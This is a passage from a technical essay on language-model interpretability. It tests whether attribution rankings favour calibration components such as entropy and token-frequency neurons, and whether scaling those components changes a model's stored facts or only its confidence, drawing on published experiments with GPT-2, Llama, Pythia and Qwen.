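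Part of the reason may be that edit success varied little, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variation in success, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up in others. An edit at a knowledge neuron could therefore succeed even if the fact is stored elsewhere.

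### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, distinguish value neurons from query neurons. Value neurons produce output that directly raises the probability of the answer. Query neurons come earlier and help activate the value neurons, even if their own output has no visible connection with the answer.

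To find value neurons, they decode the stream $h$ at a neuron's layer with and without the neuron's contribution:

$$\log p(y \mid h + n w) - \log p(y \mid h).$$

This needs no gradient. To find query neurons, they check how closely an earlier neuron's output matches the input weights of the value neurons.

Setting the ten highest-scoring value neurons to zero lowered the right answer's average probability from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama 7B, and from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT-2 Large. The top neurons in Llama came from layers 17 to 31 when the score used log probability, and from layers 23 to 31 when it used probability. A middle-layer neuron that raises an answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the log probability but only 0.009 to the probability. A late neuron that raises it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.18 to the log probability and 0.1 to the probability. Measuring probability at each layer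 therefore favours neurons that act after the answer is already likely.

Value neurons look like token-promoting components. One in GPT-2 Large favours "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other country names. *ACE* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the much newer Qwen3-8B, where the neurons with the highest importance scores correspond to meaningful vocabulary tokens. However, neither study looked for calibration components, and Yu and Ananiadou's derivation omits the final normalisation, through which entropy neurons act.

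Their comparison of methods does give weak evidence of such components. When they ranked neurons by activation alone and removed the top ten, the right answer's average probability rose in both models, to 22.9% in Llama and 8.6% in GPT-2 Large, but its average log probability fell in Llama. Removing neurons that lower the model's confidence could have this effect, since lower confidence reduces the loss when the model is wrong. The most active neurons may therefore include calibration components, while the ones that best support the answer mostly promote tokens.

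### The best case for knowledge neurons

The strongest evidence in the original study comes from comparing sentences with the same hidden answer. Dai and colleagues collected web sentences that mention both Ireland and Dublin, hid the word "Dublin", and measured the activation of the neurons for Ireland's capital. The average activation was 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" but −0.30 on a sentence about enjoying the Dublin experience in Ireland's famed city. Neurons that simply tracked the word "Dublin" should have been active on both.

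This is close to the test for a semantic feature, but the sentences also differ in how easy the missing word is to guess. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" when the model already expects it would show the same pattern. Separating these explanations would require sentences in which "Dublin" is equally predictable for reasons unrelated to its being the capital.

A defender of knowledge neurons can also point out that a few neurons can carry information about an answer without controlling it. Many others may carry the same information, which would explain why suppressing two to five neurons seldom changes the model's choice. An edit also doesn't have to work in both directions, since a model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada.

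Perhaps the best reply is that the search scored neurons only at the blank, where the model produces the answer, so it could not find neurons that respond when the model reads the word "Ireland".

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons of this kind in Qwen2.5-7B. It ranks neurons by how consistently they respond to an entity, such as Barack Obama, across different prompts. The neurons it finds also respond to aliases, misspellings and the entity's name in other languages, so they do not depend on one string of tokens. Multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number makes the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but the model still writes fluently and recalls facts about other entities about as well as before. This would be hard to explain if the neuron only regulated confidence. For many entities, activating the neuron at a placeholder word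 lets the model recall facts about the entity.

These neurons are much better candidates for semantic features than the ones at the blank. But the study chose them because they were stable across prompts, not by a gradient of the answer's probability. They support the idea that single neurons can matter for factual recall, but they don't show that ranking neurons by probability would find them.

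## What the top-ranked components turn out to be

The argument's third premise is that calibration components dominate gradient rankings. The direct way to test this is to start at the top of a ranking and find out what each component does. Few researchers have published enough of a ranking to do so. The fullest lists come from Arora and colleagues, who ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement and on the question about Dallas. Their targets were logits and differences between logits, so these rankings are only indirect evidence about a premise concerning output probability.

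### Subject–verb agreement

In the first task, the model must continue a sentence such as "The secretaries near the cars" with the right verb form, here "have" rather than "has". The sentences follow four templates. In the simplest, the verb comes straight after a two-word subject, and the other three add a phrase or a relative clause. The target is the logit of the correct form minus the logit of the incorrect one.

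For each template, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ only in whether the verb's subject is singular or plural, and the researchers used each neuron's activation on the second sentence as its baseline. They counted a neuron separately at each token position, so a five-word sentence has more than two million candidates.

They then kept the $k$ candidates with the highest scores, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived on 40 new pairs:

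$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{top } k) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{all}) - m(\text{none})}.$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference when only the candidates in brackets keep their real activations. Suppose the right verb leads by 4 logits in the intact model, by 0.2 when every neuron is set to its average activation, and by 3.8 when only the top 200 neurons keep their real activations. The faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.2)/(4 − 0.2), or about 0.95.

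With scores from RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness. Averaging those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed almost all of the preference.

A set of neurons can pass this test without containing any calibration components. An entropy neuron held at its average activation still makes its usual contribution to the length of the residual stream. Only the variation around that average is lost, and this variation just multiplies the lead of "have" over "has" by a factor probably close to 1. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between the two verb forms, but the test provides little evidence about how much probability the model assigns to either.

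### The top of the agreement ranking

RelP misses entropy neurons because it freezes the normalisation. But the detailed lists for this task come from integrated gradients on the unmodified model, which can give these neurons a score.

The choice of unit affects where the top-ranked components appear. When Arora and colleagues scored the entries of each MLP's summed output, the highest scores were heavily concentrated in the last two layers. When they scored neuron activations, using the same model, sentences and target, the highest scores were spread more evenly through the model. A finding that the top-ranked components are in late layers may therefore reflect the choice of unit as much as the model.

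They also inspected individual neurons for the template with a phrase such as "near the cars". Neurons in this model can activate negatively as well as positively, so each has two kinds of text that activate it strongly.

| Position | Neuron | Score | What activates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word before the verb | 30.11158 | 0.516 | English "it" (positive); Russian nouns and pronouns (negative) |
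| Last word before the verb | 29.10537 | 0.357 | The point just before a form of "be", in several languages |
| Last word before the verb | 30.13476 | 0.268 | The end of phrases like "Chen and Sandino" (positive); plural forms in other languages (negative) |
| Subject noun | 19.12056 | 0.151 | English plural subjects such as "they" (negative) |
| Subject noun | 17.4140 | 0.112 | Plural nouns in several languages (positive) |

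The ten highest scores all belong to neurons at the last word before the verb, and seven of those neurons are in the last three layers. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject noun ranks fifteenth. The ranking favours neurons close to the output, as the argument implies, but those that Arora and colleagues inspected appear to relate to grammatical number.

A calibration neuron would also have difficulty reaching the top of this list. If the right verb again leads by 4 logits, a neuron could score 0.516 purely by changing the length of the stream only if it made the stream about 13% shorter than the activation from the matched sentence would. There is no obvious reason for a calibration neuron to respond so differently to "secretary" and "secretaries". Further down the list, where scores are around 0.05, a difference of just over 1% would be enough, so some of the lower-ranked neurons could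 be calibration neurons.

The automatic descriptions do not settle which components are confidence regulators. Neuron 25.529 (score 0.202) is described as responding to tokens that indicate uncertainty or clarification, which sounds like a confidence regulator. But the description of its negative side lists Portuguese words such as "você" ("you") and "ele" ("he"), which fit subject–verb agreement much better.

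Arora and colleagues also ran a version of the task that comes closer to testing the premise, using a baseline of zero instead of a matched sentence. With this baseline, a neuron that is equally active on singular and plural sentences can still score. Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP to reach the same faithfulness. Calibration neurons could be part of the reason, if they rank highly under integrated gradients without helping to choose the verb. However, RelP also did better with matched sentences, where calibration neurons should matter much less, so ordinary error in the integrated gradients is a more likely explanation. The published results for this version are curves of faithfulness against the number of neurons, so they don't show which neurons ranked highest.

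### Is verb number a semantic feature?

The neurons at the subject noun meet the test for a semantic feature, because the next word is "near" whether there is one secretary or several. Number is a minimal kind of meaning, but it is a property of what the text describes.

This test no longer works at the last word before the verb. A plural subject always calls for "have", so a neuron that tracks the subject's number and one that promotes plural verb forms would be active on exactly the same sentences.

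The contexts that activate the late neurons give mixed evidence on whether these neurons only promote upcoming words or also reflect what the model has just read. Neuron 29.10537 is active just before forms of "be" in English, Dutch and Italian, as one would expect of a neuron that promotes a class of verbs. Neuron 30.11158 responds to the pronoun "it", which suggests that it also reflects what the model has just read. There is a similar doubt about the plural neuron that Niu and colleagues found in BERT.

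Swedish would offer a cleaner test, because its verbs have the same form for singular and plural subjects ("har" means both "has" and "have"). If a late neuron still distinguished one secretary from several in Swedish sentences, it would be tracking number, whereas a neuron that only promoted English verb forms should make no distinction. Several of these neurons respond to more than one language, so the experiment seems feasible.

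For now, "token-promoting component" seems the better label for the late neurons, though the tokens they promote share a grammatical property. They are not calibration components under either label, because their relevant effect is to favour one of two verbs over the other.

### The Dallas circuit

For the question about Dallas, the target was the sum of the five highest logits, and Arora and colleagues included a neuron in the circuit if its score was at least 0.5% of that sum. Only positive scores can meet this threshold, so the circuit excludes any neuron that lowers the top logits, however strongly.

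The traced circuit had 257 neurons. At 0.5% each, their scores would already add up to 129% of the target. The total can exceed 100% because the scores overlap. An early neuron gets credit for the effect it has through later neurons, and those later neurons get credit for the same effect.

Arora and colleagues interpreted the neurons using descriptions from an earlier project. A language model had written 20 descriptions of each neuron, and a second model had predicted the neuron's activations from each one. The description that gave the best predictions became the neuron's label. The 23 neurons with particularly meaningful labels formed six groups, and Arora and colleagues steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4.

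| Group | Neurons | Layers (0–31) | Top answer changed under steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | Yes |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | Yes |

The five groups that changed the answer each did so in a way that fitted their supposed role. This is good evidence that they do more than regulate confidence. Suppressing an entropy neuron would raise or lower the probability of "Austin", but would not make the model name the capital of a different state.

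The evidence is limited because the test of all six groups used a single question, with a separately chosen factor for each group. A factor of −4 also reverses the sign of a neuron's activation and quadruples its size, producing a value the neuron may never have in normal use. The "state" group may have failed because other neurons carry the same information, or because its labels are wrong.

The premise has a more serious problem. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues chose them because they looked meaningful. Their success shows that a gradient ranking can contain semantic features and token-promoting components, but we learn very little from it about the other 234 neurons.

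The exploratory forum post on Gemma 2 2B reports a similar result with its matched prompts about Dallas and San Francisco. Its attribution target was the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin", and one neuron in layer 19 accounted for 70–80% of the predicted effect. Copying the selected activations from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt raised the probability of "Sacramento" from 0.07% to 15.4%, just behind "Austin", whose logit hardly changed. A component that only rescales the logits could not move one token past dozens of others. The result comes from about 20 hours of work and mainly one pair of prompts, so it is much weaker evidence than the Llama experiments.

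### Twelve neurons that are always active

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. These neurons appeared for every dataset and at many token positions. Because they were always active, they did not seem to provide information about any particular task.

We would expect a calibration component to be active on every topic, as these 12 neurons are, but Arora and colleagues did not test them for that role. They removed the neurons from the circuit, so the absence of topic-independent neurons from the published version is not evidence against the premise.

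Still, the removed neurons are unlikely to be entropy neurons of the kind found in GPT-2. With the normalisation frozen, a neuron that only increases the norm of the residual stream scores zero, but these neurons scored high enough to enter the circuit. They are also in different layers, ranging from layer 2 to layer 23, so none is in the last eight layers, where the most influential calibration components are found according to the argument's second premise.

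Another possible explanation is that the target, the sum of the five highest logits, gives high scores to neurons that raise every logit equally. A neuron that always writes the same vector could easily score high this way. It would resemble the constantly active neurons that Katz and Belinkov found in GPT-2 Medium.

To find out, one could set each of the 12 neurons to zero and measure the output probabilities. If the probabilities stayed the same, the neuron's high score would be an artefact of the target. If the entropy changed on many topics while the top token stayed the same, the neuron would be a calibration component. Replacing the activation with its average instead of zero could miss the effect of a constantly active neuron.

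### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) inspects the top-ranked components of two Anthropic models, a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The components are features of a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the outputs of a model's MLPs using a small number of active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers.

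An attribution graph shows how the features active on a given prompt affect one another and the output logits. The features are ranked by their total influence, along all paths through the graph, on the logits of the likely next tokens. Each logit is weighted by its token's probability, but the targets are still the logits, not the probabilities. The graph is then cut down to the features responsible for about 80% of the influence, typically about a tenth of them.

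The features near the output mostly promote particular tokens. When the small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph contains features for the individual words, features that promote a word's first letter in the right position, and features that promote "DAG" itself. On a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. One path raises the logits of several sports, and another starts from Jordan's name and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". Ameisen and colleagues find that token-promoting features are common in late layers, and more abstract features in middle layers.

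Even a token-promoting feature may depend on context. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The "say during" features also became more specialised as the transcoder grew. They may represent different situations that call for the word, in which case the label "say during" leaves out part of what they represent.

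These graphs could not have revealed entropy neurons acting through the normalisation, because Ameisen and colleagues hold the normalisation denominators constant, along with the attention patterns, to make the interactions between features linear. When they perturbed the model and compared the result with the prediction of their linear version, the two agreed fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the predicted size of the effect became far less accurate than its direction. They think holding the denominators constant may cause this error, which is one of the method's main ones.

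Their simplified diagrams also deliberately leave out some features. For example, a diagram of an addition problem may omit features that recognise the prompt as mathematics. The model relies on these features, but they are less interesting to a reader. A diagram could omit a calibration component for the same reason.

### The gradient of an internal direction

A target inside the model gives a very different list. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, builds on the finding that models refuse requests when their residual stream points far enough in a certain direction. The target is how far the stream points in this direction at layer 15 on the prompt's last token. The researchers took the gradient of this target at layer 5 and scored SAE features by how closely their output directions matched the gradient, summed over the prompt's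 tokens.

They wrote three harmless prompts that they thought were close to the border of what the model would refuse. The top features were nearly all topics:

| Prompt | Among the five highest-scoring features |
|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination |
| A laboratory test of a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Danger, scams, concealment |

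The features with the most negative scores for the hugging prompt included ones for social gestures, greetings and farewells. The researchers could give 13 of the top 15 features a short label. They chose layer 5 arbitrarily, and three prompts are too few to show how often the method gives such readable results.

This list contains no calibration components because the method takes the gradient of a target at layer 15 with respect to layer 5. It therefore cannot measure the effect of anything in the later layers or of the final normalisation, which comes after them.

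The score also leaves out the feature's own activation, so a feature can rank first even if it is inactive on the prompt. The list shows which topics would push the model towards the refusal direction if they were present. Sexual features can therefore rank highly for a question about hugging even if the model did not represent the question as sexual.

### The outcome of a whole answer

The ranking closest to a probability target comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*. Their method, Integrated Policy Gradient, scores components by their contribution to the success of a complete chain of reasoning. Whether an answer is correct has no gradient, so they borrow a technique from reinforcement learning: they take the gradient of the log probability of every token the model wrote and weight it by how well the answer turned out. With a baseline of zero, the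 score of component $i$ is

$$A_i = \sum_t h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathrm{E}\!\left[\,R\;\frac{\partial \log p(a_t)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\right] d\alpha,$$

where $h_{t,i}$ is the component's activation when the model writes token $a_t$, and the gradient is evaluated at the fraction $\alpha$ of that activation. The weight $R$ is positive when the answer was better than expected and negative when it was worse.

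Calibration components can score well under this target. Suppose the next token decides whether the answer will be right, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. A component that sharpens the distribution makes the right token more likely, so it gets a positive score, even though it doesn't help work out which token is right. If the probabilities were reversed, it would get a negative score. Its average score over many questions will be high if the model usually prefers the right token.

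The components that Li and colleagues found behave differently. They scored SAE features of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model trained for mathematics, and set the top-ranked ones to zero. Accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%, compared with 59.8% when they removed random features. On general instructions, the model's score fell from 12.1% to 10.8%, while removing random features lowered it further, to 9.8%.

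Dividing all the logits by the same number cannot explain the fall in accuracy, because the model always wrote its most likely token in these tests, and the division doesn't change which token that is. Token frequency components can change it, so this reasoning does not rule them out, but removing them would probably do more damage to ordinary text.

Li and colleagues also examined the texts that most strongly activate some of these features. One feature responds to explicit calculations such as "0.25 * 80", another to plans such as "Let's start with the first step", and a third to summaries that begin with "Therefore". They interpret these as features for calculating, planning and summarising. That may be right, but the third feature could also be responding to the word "Therefore" itself. As with the verb neurons, it would help to test whether the feature stays active when the model sums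 up in different words.

The choice of target changed the ranking a lot. In a separate comparison, Li and colleagues scored individual entries of the residual stream (which they call neurons) and compared the top 5% with a reference list based on setting groups of entries to zero. For the Qwen model, their method's selection overlapped with the reference list by 0.305. Ordinary integrated gradients reached 0.091, not much better than the 0.064 of a random selection. Many of the entries that matter for a single prediction evidently do not matter for the final answer.

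### The missing count

None of these rankings tests the third premise as stated. A test would need to use an output probability as the target, let normalisation vary, and count how many top-ranked components regulate confidence. No published study appears to report such a count for entropy neurons or token frequency neurons. The closest evidence is Balogh's lists for GPT-2 Small, which cover only the last layer. In those lists, an entropy neuron recurs across unrelated prompts.

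The experiment would be fairly easy. The first step is to identify the calibration neurons before computing any gradients, so that the ranking cannot influence the labels. LogitVar and the share of the output vector in the near-null space identify candidate entropy neurons, and *Context Copying Modulation* uses the same two measures. Ablating the candidates with and without frozen normalisation would then confirm which ones act through normalisation.

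Pythia 410M would be a good model to start with, because Stolfo and colleagues have already identified six token frequency neurons in its last layer. Besides 23.417, two of them (23.3412 and 23.87) affected entropy significantly more than random neurons did when clipped on repeated text.

The second step is to score every neuron by the gradient of the correct token's log probability, without freezing the normalisation. The prompts should include both confident and uncertain predictions, because the mix affects how much calibration components contribute to the average score. One run should use zero as the baseline, and another should use a matched prompt. Repeating each run with the normalisation frozen would show which neurons' ranks depend on the scale term.

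The third step is to count the neurons, which requires defining "dominate." GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons. If only the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied count as calibration components, a random set of 100 neurons would contain 0.016 of them on average, so finding even one in the top 100 would be about 60 times the number expected by chance. But all six could fill only six of the 100 places. They could make up most of a top ten or supply a large part of the total score, but they could not make up most of a long list.

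Many other neurons may regulate confidence slightly while also promoting particular tokens, and these would be left out of a count of pure types. It would be better to split each neuron's score into its direct and scale terms, then measure how much of the direct term follows the token-frequency pattern. Adding up the sizes of these parts over the top 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons would show how much of the ranking comes from calibration effects.

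The premise would have strong support if calibration effects made up most of the total in every run with free normalisation. If they did so only with a zero baseline, the premise would hold for rankings of single prompts but not for rankings that compare matched prompts. I think the second outcome is more likely, because comparing matched prompts filters out entropy neurons that are equally active on both.

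## Whether scaling components changes knowledge or only token confidence

The argument's fourth premise is that scaling a calibration component changes how much a model hedges but not what it knows. Whether this is true depends partly on what counts as knowing. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may still pick Canberra from a list, and a model trained to stop saying "Canberra" may start saying it again after a little more training.

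### Six tests of knowledge

Suppose the fact is that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that each city's name is a single token. There are at least six ways to test whether a model knows it, roughly in order of strength.

| Test | Example | Can rescaling all logits change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer | "The capital of Australia is" gives "Canberra" | No |
| Ranking | "Canberra" ranks above "Sydney", and "Sydney" above "Perth" | No |
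| Forced choice | The model picks the letter next to "Canberra" | No, if each option is one token |
| Paraphrase and reversal | "Canberra is the capital of" gives "Australia" | No, if the answer is one token |
| Further inference | The model can name the lake in the middle of Australia's capital | No, if the model always writes its top token |
| Retraining | After the model stops giving the answer, brief training on other capitals brings it back | Does not arise, because the answer was never lost |

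A pure rescaling multiplies every logit by the same positive number, so it never changes the ranking of the tokens. At a single step, it therefore doesn't change the top answer or the choice between lettered options, however the question is worded. If the model always writes its most likely token (greedy decoding), rescaling at every step leaves the whole text unchanged. Neurons in the final layer can affect later steps only by changing which token is written, because no later position uses that layer's output.

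Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the only linear transformations of the logits, $z \to Wz + b$, that preserve the top token for every possible $z$ are a positive rescaling plus a shift shared by all tokens.

When answers span several tokens, scaling all logits equally can change which answer is most probable. Suppose one answer starts with a token of probability 0.4 followed by a token of probability 1, for a total of 0.40. Another has two tokens of probability 0.6 each, for a total of 0.36. If there are only two candidates at each uncertain step, doubling all logits turns 0.6 into 0.69 and 0.4 into 0.31. The totals become 0.31 and 0.48, so the second answer is now more probable. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (2023) makes the general point that rescaling each step separately differs from rescaling the distribution over whole texts.

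These tests treat knowledge as present or absent, but confidence may be part of knowing. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures how firmly a model holds a fact by combining entropy with a "breaking" temperature, at which the model loses confidence in its answer. Temperature is the number that divides all logits before the model samples a token. If an answer breaks at a temperature of 1.5, a neuron that makes the residual stream 25% longer lowers the breaking point to 1.2. By this measure, an entropy neuron weakens every fact the model holds. This is a reasonable use of the word "knowledge", but it makes the fourth premise false by definition, so the six tests are more useful here.

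### The case for a change in confidence only

Stolfo and colleagues found that removing entropy neurons changes the entropy on ordinary text but seldom the top token. *INTRYGUE* (2026) extends the result on entropy to question answering. Replacing the activations of the 30 strongest entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of the generated answers in three models on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about short passages. Doing the same to 50 random neurons in the same layer had almost no effect. Joshi and colleagues added a direction to the residual stream of Phi-2, which improved the model's calibration without reducing its accuracy.

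Changing the temperature is a cleaner test of rescaling because it only rescales the logits. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compares temperatures of 0 and 1 in four recent models on 1,094 questions. At 0 a model always writes its top token, and at 1 it samples from its unmodified distribution. The share of questions with complete recall differed by at most 0.46 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant. The comparison doesn't include temperatures above 1, so it gives little evidence about the effect of making a model less confident than normal.

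Rescaling also changes confidence while changing as little else as possible, in a mathematical sense. Mattei and Loureiro discuss a known theorem for distributions that have a single most likely token and give every token nonzero probability. Under this theorem, the distribution closest to the original in KL divergence, among all those with a given entropy, is a rescaled version of the original.

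Scaling a single component may also change neither knowledge nor confidence. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports ablating, one at a time, 300 SAE features chosen because they were often active and their activity correlated with a measure of whether the model was right. On average, ablating one changed expected calibration error by only about 0.01 percentage points and barely affected accuracy. Steering with the 128 features that had the largest individual effects made both accuracy and calibration slightly worse. A component's correlation with correctness therefore appears to be weak evidence that the component controls correctness.

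### Entropy neurons and false statements in the prompt

*Context Copying Modulation* provides the most direct evidence against the premise. Its prompts state something false and then repeat the beginning of the sentence, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer from stored knowledge ("France"), copy the prompt ("Italy") or say something else ("Spain"). For each subject, the researchers chose three false answers that the model had assigned very low probability, so that it was unlikely to have learned them in training.

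They selected about 6 to 14 entropy neurons in the last layer of each of five models and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over these prompts. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of neurons of the same size. The table shows how often the source of the answer changed, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

| Model | Any change of source | From stored knowledge to prompt | From neither to prompt |
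|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 0.0% (1.2%) | 3.3% (0.4%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.0% (0.7%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% (0.2%) | 2.5% (0.3%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 2.2% (0.6%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.9%) | 6.2% (0.2%) |

The first column is a share of all prompts. The other two are shares of the prompts that the intact model answered from stored knowledge or from neither source.

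All answers came from greedy decoding, so a pure rescaling could not have changed any of them. The neurons must also do something else. The effect is small, though it may be somewhat larger than the first column shows, because switching between two answers in the "neither" group does not count as a change of source.

The paper concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the prompt. In four of the five models, this fits the results for answers that had come from neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. Changes from stored knowledge to the prompt matter most for the fourth premise, but they exceeded the control only in Phi-1.5 and Mistral 7B. In one such case, the prompt stated that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and Phi-1.5 answered "English" before the ablation and "Japanese" after it.

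Even this is not necessarily a loss of knowledge. If the ablated model still answers "English" when the false sentence is absent, the neurons affected which source the model relied on, not what it had stored. Asking the same questions without the false sentences would settle this.

Stronger interventions are harder to reconcile with the premise. Setting the entropy neurons of Llama 3 8B to three standard deviations above their averages, or to the highest activation seen on these prompts if that was lower, changed the source in 99.5% of cases. The same intervention changed it in 7.8% of cases in GPT-2 Small and 1.0% in Phi-1.5. Each neuron's value was within its observed range, but the neurons may never all be so active at once in normal use. Still, anyone who steers a model by multiplying activations could easily reach such values, so amplifying neurons may change the answers even when ablating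 them doesn't.

### How close alternatives can swap places

An entropy neuron can change the top token in at least two ways. Its output vector may favour one leading candidate slightly over another, since the directions that the unembedding almost ignores can still separate a model's two best guesses, as Xu found. In models whose final LayerNorm adds a bias, the neuron also changes the balance between the stream and that bias:

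$$z = s\,W_U x + W_U b.$$

Lengthening the stream lowers $s$, which shrinks the first term but not the second. Suppose the right answer gets a logit of 3.0 from the stream and nothing from the bias, while a common word gets 2.6 from the stream and 0.3 from the bias. The right answer leads 3.0 to 2.9. If the stream becomes 50% longer, the common word leads 2.03 to 2.00. In GPT-2 Small, where the bias strongly favours common words, an entropy neuron should therefore act a little like a token frequency neuron. The Llama models have no such bias, so this effect cannot explain the result for Llama 3 8B.

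Token frequency neurons reorder tokens more directly. If a neuron adds $c$ times the log frequency to every logit, "Sydney" overtakes "Canberra" when

$$c\,\ln\frac{f_{\mathrm{Sydney}}}{f_{\mathrm{Canberra}}} > z_{\mathrm{Canberra}} - z_{\mathrm{Sydney}}.$$

Suppose "Sydney" is eight times as common in the training text and "Canberra" leads by 0.2 logits. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, so a shift with $c = 0.1$ is enough to change the answer. If "Canberra" led by 2 logits, the shift would have to be ten times as large.

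Such a change would appear in every paraphrase where the alternatives are equally close, so it could look like a loss of the fact. Lettered options are a better test, because the frequency of the letter "B" does not depend on the city printed next to it. If the model still picks Canberra when the options are shuffled, the neuron has changed which word the model produces but not its access to the fact. In Liu and colleagues' factorisation, the neuron has changed the weight of the token frequencies without changing the evidence from the context.

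### Sampled text over many steps

Models usually sample their text, so small changes in confidence can have large effects. Suppose a solution takes 100 tokens, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 at each step, and any wrong token spoils the result. The model succeeds 37% of the time. If there is one rival token at each step, making the residual stream about a third longer lowers 0.99 to 0.97, and the success rate falls to 5%, even though the right token is still the top choice at every step. Real models can often recover from a wrong token, so the example exaggerates the effect.

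*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar case. Its models had seen test problems during training and could reproduce memorised solutions. Their scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56, but many fell from nearly 100% to under 1% as the temperature rose towards 1.5, even though the weights did not change. The models were less likely to complete longer solutions, and when the error per token did not fall with length, the chance of completing a solution decayed exponentially.

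Flattening a model's token probabilities does not destroy what the model knows, because the right sampling rule can recover it. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that count as resolved only if the agent's patch passes the repository's tests. At a temperature of 1, Qwen3.5-9B resolved 33–37 of 100 issues, whichever sampling rule it used. At a temperature of 2, it resolved none when it sampled from the full vocabulary or with top-p, which keeps the most likely tokens until they cover a fixed share of the probability. With a rule called top-$n\sigma$, it resolved 51 at that temperature.

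Top-$n\sigma$ keeps only the tokens whose logits are within $n$ standard deviations of the highest one (here $n$ was 1). Rescaling the logits changes the standard deviation and each token's distance from the highest logit by the same factor, so the same tokens are kept. Top-p kept a median of 2 tokens per step at a temperature of 1 and about 90,000 at a temperature of 2. Roush and colleagues attribute the failures to an accumulation of small sampling errors, each of which moves the text further from anything the model can continue sensibly.

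A temperature of 2 has the same effect as doubling the length of the final residual stream. A neuron that writes orthogonally to the rest of the stream would need to supply three quarters of the resulting squared length to double it. Few neurons are likely to contribute that much, so scaling one entropy neuron by a moderate factor should rarely ruin a long text. It could still change which text a model samples.

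A component that makes a model's token predictions more confident can make its whole answers more varied. Suppose a model answers "No" and stops with probability 0.4, and otherwise begins with "The" and then chooses among ten equally likely words. The entropy of the whole answer is 2.05 nats. Doubling the logits makes the model more confident about the first token and leaves the ten-way choice unchanged, but the total entropy rises to 2.21 nats because the model reaches that choice more often. Mattei and Loureiro give a similar counterexample with two binary tokens.

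Reducing the hedging may make a model's writing more coherent but its probabilities worse. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that temperatures below 1 lowered the entropy but increased the loss on real text.

### Scalars that flip an answer

The premise concerns calibration components, but claims about steering often involve components that change the answer itself. Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, learned how much to scale the outputs of attention blocks and MLPs so as to flip a model's choice between two tokens. Each output vector $h$ becomes

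$$\tilde h = h\,(1 + \beta\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned number for that layer and token position, and $\beta$ sets the strength and direction of the whole intervention. At $\beta = 1$ the right token should win, and at $\beta = -1$ the wrong one. Training also penalised changes to the rest of the output distribution and rewarded using few scalars.

In one of the two tasks, the prompt states that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital of Germany. In the other, the model must identify which person received something. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. In GPT-2 XL, intervening after every layer on a 19-token prompt needs 912 scalars. Steering vectors need about 1.46 million numbers because they add a separate learned vector at each layer and token position. On these tasks, the scalars balanced successful flips against side effects about as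 well as the vectors did.

A pure rescaling of the logits cannot explain this, so the scaled outputs must carry information that distinguishes "Berlin" from "Paris".

Stoehr and colleagues also used attribution scores directly as the scalars. On a capital-city prompt in GPT-2 Small, scores from activation patching and attribution patching both flipped the model's answer, and the same scores worked on a prompt about a different country. Scores from direct logit attribution did not work. The attribution patching result is a small demonstration that scaling outputs in proportion to their gradient scores, with a logit difference as the target, can change the answer.

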